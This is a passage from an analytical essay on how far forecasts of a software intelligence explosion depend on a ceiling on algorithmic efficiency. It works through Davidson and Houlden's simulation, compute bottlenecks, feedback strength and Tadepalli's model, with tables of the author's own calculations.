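Byrnes expects language models to help researchers find the next paradigm only as much as programming libraries and search engines help them now. He isn't sure it would matter to him if he were wrong, because he is mainly concerned with what happens after the shift. If the claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis by AI models in October 2026 holds up, it would be evidence that current systems can find important new ideas. That ability may not extend to finding a new paradigm, because a computer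 can check a mathematical proof step by step, while a proposed learning algorithm may look useless until somebody has developed it for years.

People also disagree about how different a method has to be to count as a new paradigm. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* treats this as a matter of degree and lists the main discoveries behind today's language models, from the neural networks of the 1950s, through modern deep learning in about 2010 and the Transformer in 2017, to models that reason at length before answering in 2024. If each of these was a new paradigm, recent trends already include several shifts, and another wouldn't necessarily affect the forecasts. But the trends include no such shifts if a new paradigm has to be as basic a change as the invention of neural networks. Byrnes's algorithm would presumably branch off from this history long before the Transformer.

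Developers might also combine the old and new methods. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* asked why they couldn't give a brain-like system far more imitation learning than any person gets, perhaps 1e26 FLOP of it on the best available data. The reader expected this to improve the system and make the takeoff more gradual. Such a hybrid could start from the abilities of existing language models, and its developers would have a use for large data centres even if the new part of the algorithm needed very little computation.

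Kokotajlo raises the possibility of modeling new paradigms as having some chance each year of changing a trend's slope. Suppose this chance is 5% in a year of research at today's speed (an invented figure). If automated research fits three such years into one, the chance that a new paradigm appears in that year is about 14%, and if it fits in ten, about 40% (own arithmetic). This assumes that new paradigms come from the same kind of work as ordinary progress, which may be false. If it is roughly true, a model that excludes paradigm shifts is least reliable in its fastest scenarios.

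## How far conclusions about an intelligence explosion depend on the limit

A ceiling on software efficiency affects a forecast only if progress comes close enough for the ceiling to slow it down. In a paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimated the size of a software intelligence explosion with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with inputs drawn at random from chosen ranges. The software loop produced at least three years of AI progress in one year in 57% of the runs, and at least ten years in 18%. The ten-year result depends much more on the height of the ceiling than the three-year result does.

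### Three years and ten years

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Starting returns to software R&D (r0) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of more parallel labour on the pace (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Headroom in OOMs | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden treat every value of the headroom as equally likely and spread the other three inputs evenly on a logarithmic scale. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so software alone would have to improve six times as fast as it has recently to produce three years of AI progress in one year.

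Most of the one-year results could come from the initial speed-up alone. If progress kept the pace it had on ASARA's first day, with no acceleration, slowing or ceiling, three years of progress would fit into one year whenever the initial speed-up was at least 6, and ten years of progress would fit whenever it was at least 20.

| Result | Published chance | Chance at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|
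| 3 years of progress in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

*The last column is own arithmetic, from the published range for the initial speed-up.*

The one-year figures are almost the same with and without feedback, because the runs in which progress accelerates roughly cancel out the runs in which it slows. Feedback affects the four-month figures more. Ten years of progress in four months would need a constant speed-up of 60, which is outside the range, so every run that achieves it must have accelerated a lot.

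The limit also caps the total progress a run can make, however fast it goes. The paper's conversion equates one OOM of headroom with one year of progress, so a run needs at least 10 OOMs to produce ten years of progress. This rules out the 40% of runs that have less. The 18% that succeed must come from the other 60%, so about three in ten of those succeed (own arithmetic). Every run has enough headroom for three years of progress.

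Davidson and Houlden also ran a gradual variant, in which AI speeds up research by a growing amount over five years until it reaches its full effect. This variant starts from today's software and assumes that efficiency can improve by 9 to 19 orders of magnitude before reaching the limit, and that r is between 0.57 and 5.1. Both ranges are higher than in the main simulation. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, while the chance of three years of progress in one year rose only to 59%.

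The ceiling's contribution to the rise to 32% is hard to separate out, because two inputs changed at once and the speed-up also arrived differently. If three in ten of the runs with enough headroom had still succeeded, the new headroom range alone would have given 27%. But progress before the fastest year uses up some of that headroom, so this overstates the ceiling's share. In a cleaner comparison, Davidson added 6 OOMs to the top of the headroom range and changed nothing else, which added about 10 percentage points.

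### Peak speed

The ceiling has a larger effect on the maximum speed of progress than on the total made in a year. Progress is fastest when r has fallen to 1. Until then, each doubling of software multiplies the pace by 2^(p(1 − 1/r)), while r falls in a straight line. Adding up the exponents from the start to the turning point, with the doublings treated as a smooth curve, gives

peak pace / initial pace = 2^(p × D × [1 − (1 + ln r0)/r0])

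where D is the headroom in doublings of software. This holds when r0 is above 1.

Converting OOMs into doublings takes some care because the model counts software in units of parallel labour. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and has supplied half of AI progress. A year of overall progress is then worth two years of software progress, or eight doublings, so 10 OOMs of headroom would be 80 doublings. The table uses this rate of eight doublings per OOM. Their assumptions can also give a lower rate of 6.6, because a tenfold gain in training efficiency is 3.3 doublings of efficiency, and they count each of those as two doublings of software.

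| Headroom | r0 = 1.2 | r0 = 2.4 | r0 = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 OOMs | 1.1 | 4.3 | 11 |
| 6 OOMs | 1.2 | 8.9 | 39 |
| 10 OOMs | 1.3 | 38 | 440 |
| 16 OOMs | 1.5 | 340 | 17,000 |

*Peak pace as a multiple of the pace just after ASARA. Own arithmetic, with p = 0.3.*

The height of the ceiling hardly affects the peak at the median r0 of 1.2, but it has a large effect at 2.4, because the peak grows exponentially with the distance to the ceiling. At 2.4, halving that distance from 10 OOMs to 5 reduces the peak to its square root, from 38 to about 6. Assuming 6.6 doublings per OOM instead of eight reduces the peak from 38 to about 20.

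The largest numbers in the table are too high to take literally. With an initial speed-up of 8, a peak of 38 would mean that software doubled every seven hours, which leaves no time to train a new system. The model's retraining variant, in which a developer uses some of each gain to shorten training runs, lowers that peak to about 25 (own arithmetic). The variant barely changes the simulated probabilities, which are 57% for three years and 19% for ten. A fixed minimum time for each round of development, which neither version includes, would lower the peak much further.

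The amount of progress in the first year is a more useful measure, and one can calculate it from the same rule.

| Starting returns (r0) | 6 OOMs of headroom | 11 OOMs | 16 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| 2.4 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 14.6 |

*Years of AI progress in the first year after ASARA. Own arithmetic, with an initial speed-up of 8, p = 0.3 and eight doublings per OOM.*

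If returns are low, software progress slows long before it nears the ceiling, so even a 10-OOM error in the ceiling would have no noticeable effect on the forecast. At median returns, the whole published range of headroom changes the result by less than two years. With r0 at 2.4, software covers more than 90% of the distance to the ceiling within a year, so a forecast of how much progress the explosion brings depends almost entirely on the estimate of the ceiling. The weakness of the evidence for the limit therefore matters most to people who expect a large explosion.

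### Using the ceiling twice

The ceiling makes r fall during the simulation, and an earlier assumption about the ceiling also lowers r's starting value. Davidson and Houlden lowered r from 1.7 today to 1.2 at ASARA because they assumed that the ceiling was 10 orders of magnitude away and that software would improve by three orders of magnitude before ASARA.

The same step gives a different starting value of r if the ceiling is different. If the ceiling is 6 OOMs away, r loses 0.28 per OOM and starts at 0.85, so progress slows from the start. If the ceiling is 16 OOMs away, r starts at about 1.4. Progress never accelerates if the ceiling is less than 7.3 OOMs away (own arithmetic). The height of the ceiling can therefore determine whether an explosion happens, as well as how large it gets.

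The step from 1.7 to 1.2 is based on the distance from today's software to the ceiling, whereas the headroom of 6 to 16 OOMs is counted from ASARA. If ASARA is three OOMs ahead of today's software, 6 OOMs of headroom becomes 9 when counted from today. Counted that way, the starting returns vary less, though the peak still depends on the ceiling more than it does in the published model.

| Headroom after ASARA | Peak if r0 is always 1.2 | r0 if it depends on the ceiling | Peak with that r0 |
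|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | 1.2 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| 11 OOMs | 1.3 | 1.34 | 1.9 |
| 16 OOMs | 1.5 | 1.43 | 3.9 |

*Own arithmetic, with p = 0.3 and r at 1.7 today.*

In the simulation, a run with a nearby ceiling is as likely to have high returns (r0) as a run with a distant one. Linking r0 to the headroom would make both very small and very large explosions more common. The effect on the published percentages would probably be modest, because the highest value in the range for r0 is nine times the lowest, while moving the ceiling across its whole range changes r0 by a factor of only 1.3 on the consistent reading, or 1.6 on the other.

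### If deep learning has a lower ceiling

All these figures assume that AI researchers can reach the published ceiling. Suppose instead that deep learning stops improving at 4 OOMs (an invented figure) above ASARA and nobody finds another method during the explosion. The explosion could then bring at most four years of progress, and the chance of ten years would be zero at any value of r.

If the ceiling were only 4 OOMs above ASARA, software might or might not make three years of progress in the first year. With the other inputs at their medians, it would make about 2.7 years of progress, compared with 4.4 if the ceiling were 11 OOMs away. With r0 at 2.4, it would make 3.9 years of progress and then almost stop. The lower ceiling should also reduce r0. If r is 1.7 today and reaches zero 4 OOMs after ASARA, it would be about 0.97 when ASARA arrives, so progress would never accelerate (own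 arithmetic).

Burtsev models what happens when researchers then find a new paradigm. His reproduction number compares how much an improvement raises future research productivity with how much harder it makes the next improvement. Gains amplify themselves while the number is above 1. As software approaches the limit of a paradigm, the number falls towards zero if the feedback stays finite. A new architecture can raise the limit and push the number back above 1, so there may be several bursts of acceleration with slow periods between them.

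In one of his scenarios, the feedback is strong enough to amplify progress early on, but the number that measures it has dropped to about 0.75 by the time AI is halfway to the paradigm's limit. If a breakthrough at that point doubled the limit, the number would jump to about 2.2 (own arithmetic). In that case, an explosion that stopped at the limit of deep learning would only have paused. The length of the pause would depend on how good the AI researchers were at finding new methods, which estimates of headroom don't measure.

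Burtsev's scenarios also show that a limit on its own says little about how fast AI improves. He places general AI at 50% of the way to a fixed limit and superintelligence at 80%. Getting from one to the other takes 72 years without feedback and less than six months with the strongest feedback he tries. He chose the parameters to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, so these times aren't forecasts.

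### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

A shortage of chips for experiments could end an explosion early, depending on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1, so more labour always helps. If the elasticity is below 1, a given amount of compute limits the pace of research, however much labour is added.

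If labour and compute start with equal weight and the elasticity is e, unlimited labour can multiply the research input by at most 2^(e/(1 − e)). This maximum is 2 when e is 0.5, 16 when e is 0.8 and 512 when e is 0.9. ASARA starts with 900 times as much labour as the human researchers supplied. If e is 0.8, that first jump multiplies the research input by about 8, and later increases in AI labour can only double it again (own arithmetic). In that case, the company would get a large one-off increase in speed and then very little feedback.

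A small difference in the elasticity therefore matters more here than several orders of magnitude of headroom, and nobody has measured the elasticity well. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, and call the findings inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. This split indicates how heavily current research relies on experiments, but it doesn't measure how well a much larger workforce could manage without more of them.

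Davidson and Houlden give two reasons to think the bottleneck may be weaker than it looks. The first concerns experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, which they consider the most important kind. Companies haven't been able to run more of these as their compute has grown, because the largest runs have grown too. Progress has continued anyway, so it doesn't necessarily require more of them. This is a good point about the past, but in an intelligence explosion hundreds of times as many researchers would be competing for the same chips.

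The second reason is that an abundant workforce could use its compute better, by running smaller experiments, choosing them more carefully and catching bugs before they waste a run. The *AI 2027* forecasters considered such sources of speed-up and estimated a factor of 5 for an AI that matches the best human coders, and 417 for one that matches the best researchers in every respect. The difference comes mostly from judgement about how much good research taste helps, so the strength of the reply depends on that judgement.

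Compute for training may be a bottleneck as well. Researchers have found that some of the most valuable inventions of the past decade save more computation in larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues turn this into an extreme example:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only while A is below T. If T stays at 100 and A is 20 when the loop begins, better algorithms can make the system five times as capable, but after that they don't help until the developer gets more chips. The chips would then set a much lower ceiling than one based on the best possible algorithm. Researchers might get past that ceiling if, knowing their hardware was fixed, they could find methods better suited to it.

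### An explosion of one order of magnitude

Davidson and Houlden expect a software intelligence explosion to last for at least several OOMs of algorithmic progress, but they report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt it would last for more than one. If Erdil and Barnett are right, it makes no difference whether the ceiling is 6 or 16 OOMs away. One OOM takes a year at the recent pace of progress, and with an initial speed-up of 8 the explosion would end in about three months.

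The two sides may be closer than they seem, because an explosion can be said to last until progress stops accelerating or until it falls back to today's pace. With r0 at 1.2 and 11 OOMs of headroom, progress in Davidson and Houlden's model accelerates for only 1.8 OOMs. It then slows, but software still improves faster than it does today until it has gained about 6 OOMs (own arithmetic). If only the accelerating part counts as the explosion, Davidson and Houlden's median case is less than an OOM away from Erdil and Barnett's limit.

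Cunningham and colleagues describe a mechanism that could stop progress this early. Suppose training a system requires two processes and AI can make only one of them more efficient. The total resources needed fall quickly at first, but the other process soon accounts for nearly all of what is left. If the process that AI can't improve used 10% of the original resources, efficiency can rise by at most a factor of 10, or one OOM. They call the result a "growth spurt". Individual parts of the software may also have low limits. For example, if the low-level programs that run a network already use half of a chip's capacity, they can become at most twice as efficient.

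The estimate that algorithms for small training runs improved only about 20-fold in a decade also fits Erdil and Barnett's view, since that is 1.3 orders of magnitude at a roughly fixed scale. But human researchers made those gains, and most of those researchers were working on larger systems.

A growth spurt is easiest to imagine when AI can do some kinds of research and not others. ASARA can by definition do all of it, so a spurt after ASARA would have to end because some part of the software was close to its limit, or because improving it took experiments that the company couldn't afford. Either is possible, but a limit of one OOM is hard to reconcile with human learning, which seems to be about 4 OOMs more efficient than ASARA's training, unless the AI researchers can't develop the methods that would close this gap.

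### How strong the feedback is now

A company with plenty of headroom and compute would still see no explosion if better AI added too little to its research. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities to find out whether progress can accelerate without more people or chips:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. They put the returns to research at 1 and the last quantity at about 6.5. The middle quantity then has to exceed 1/6.5, so each additional ECI point must increase research effort by about 15%. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

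There is little direct evidence of how much each point raises engineers' productivity, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In 2026, Anthropic's staff said that a more recent model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be 4% per point (own arithmetic).

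They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration, but that it is getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, and an average over 16 points would hide a recent rise.

The conclusion also depends on how fast software has been improving. With Epoch AI's faster estimate, the returns to research would be 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The fourfold productivity gain would then be more than enough, but the twofold gain would still fall short (own arithmetic). The conclusion therefore depends on the productivity gain and the pace of software progress, both of which are poorly measured, and not on the ceiling.

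Even a firm answer for 2026 wouldn't contradict Davidson and Houlden, because their simulation starts only after AI can do all the research. While people still do a large share of it, a better AI improves only part of the process. Their 57% is also conditional on ASARA existing, whereas most forecasts include the chance that it doesn't arrive in time. Cunningham and colleagues mention an August 2025 survey that asked how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave it 8%.

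The same paper also raises the possibility that software might become much more efficient at tasks a computer can check, including the search for faster algorithms, while broader abilities hardly improved. Efficiency would then grow faster and faster, with its limit still far off, but what AI could do in the rest of the economy wouldn't improve to match. A forecast in OOMs of efficiency would look the same in this case as in an explosion in general ability.

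### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that the usual models are wrong to treat better AI as simply more AI. In a model that measures all research labour in one unit, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than the scientist who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and distinguishes improvements in capability from improvements in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks.

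An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything back. In his model, research can grow by at most a factor of

1 / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − e))

where a is the automated share of tasks and e is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, for which he uses 0.61. With half of the tasks automated, even unlimited AI labour would increase research only about 6-fold. With 90% automated, the maximum is about 370-fold (own arithmetic). If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks, and the number of automated researchers never grows.

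Tadepalli then estimates the returns to each kind of improvement. For efficiency, he divides its growth rate of 0.92 a year by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, both measured as logarithms, and gets 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete, which had been doubling every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needed people, and that a little under half of the growth comes from software. This gives returns of 3.45. An intelligence explosion requires both numbers to be above 1, which happens in 49% of the draws in his simulation. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of them.

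He doesn't present 49% as the probability of an explosion. The data come from different periods, and the published rates of efficiency progress, which account for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, differ by a factor of 10. His model leaves out compute for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely. It also leaves out superhuman research taste and never reaches full automation, so it doesn't apply to the situation that Davidson and Houlden simulate. In their simulation, the capability condition has already been met and only something like the efficiency condition remains.

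Tadepalli's model also has no ceiling. He defines an explosion by what happens as technology improves without end, so any ceiling would rule one out under his definition. His estimate of the returns for efficiency is 1.07, only slightly above the 1 needed for progress to accelerate. If returns started there and fell in a straight line to zero over 10 orders of magnitude, progress would accelerate for only about 0.7 orders of magnitude (own arithmetic). In discussing policy, he notes that reducing the returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model.

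| Model | Chance that progress accelerates on fixed chips | What the chance refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | about 60% | r above 1 when ASARA arrives |
| Tadepalli | 49% | both conditions hold, with no full automation |
| AI Futures Model | 38% | better research taste alone is enough |

These chances refer to different events, so their average would mean little. None of the three calculations includes the height of the ceiling as an uncertain input, although an assumed ceiling affects Davidson and Houlden's figure through the starting value of r. Davidson and Houlden also give about a 20% chance that the explosion would be faster than the median scenario in *AI 2027*. That estimate does depend on the ceiling, because a very fast explosion in their model requires both high returns and a ceiling far above the starting level of software efficiency.
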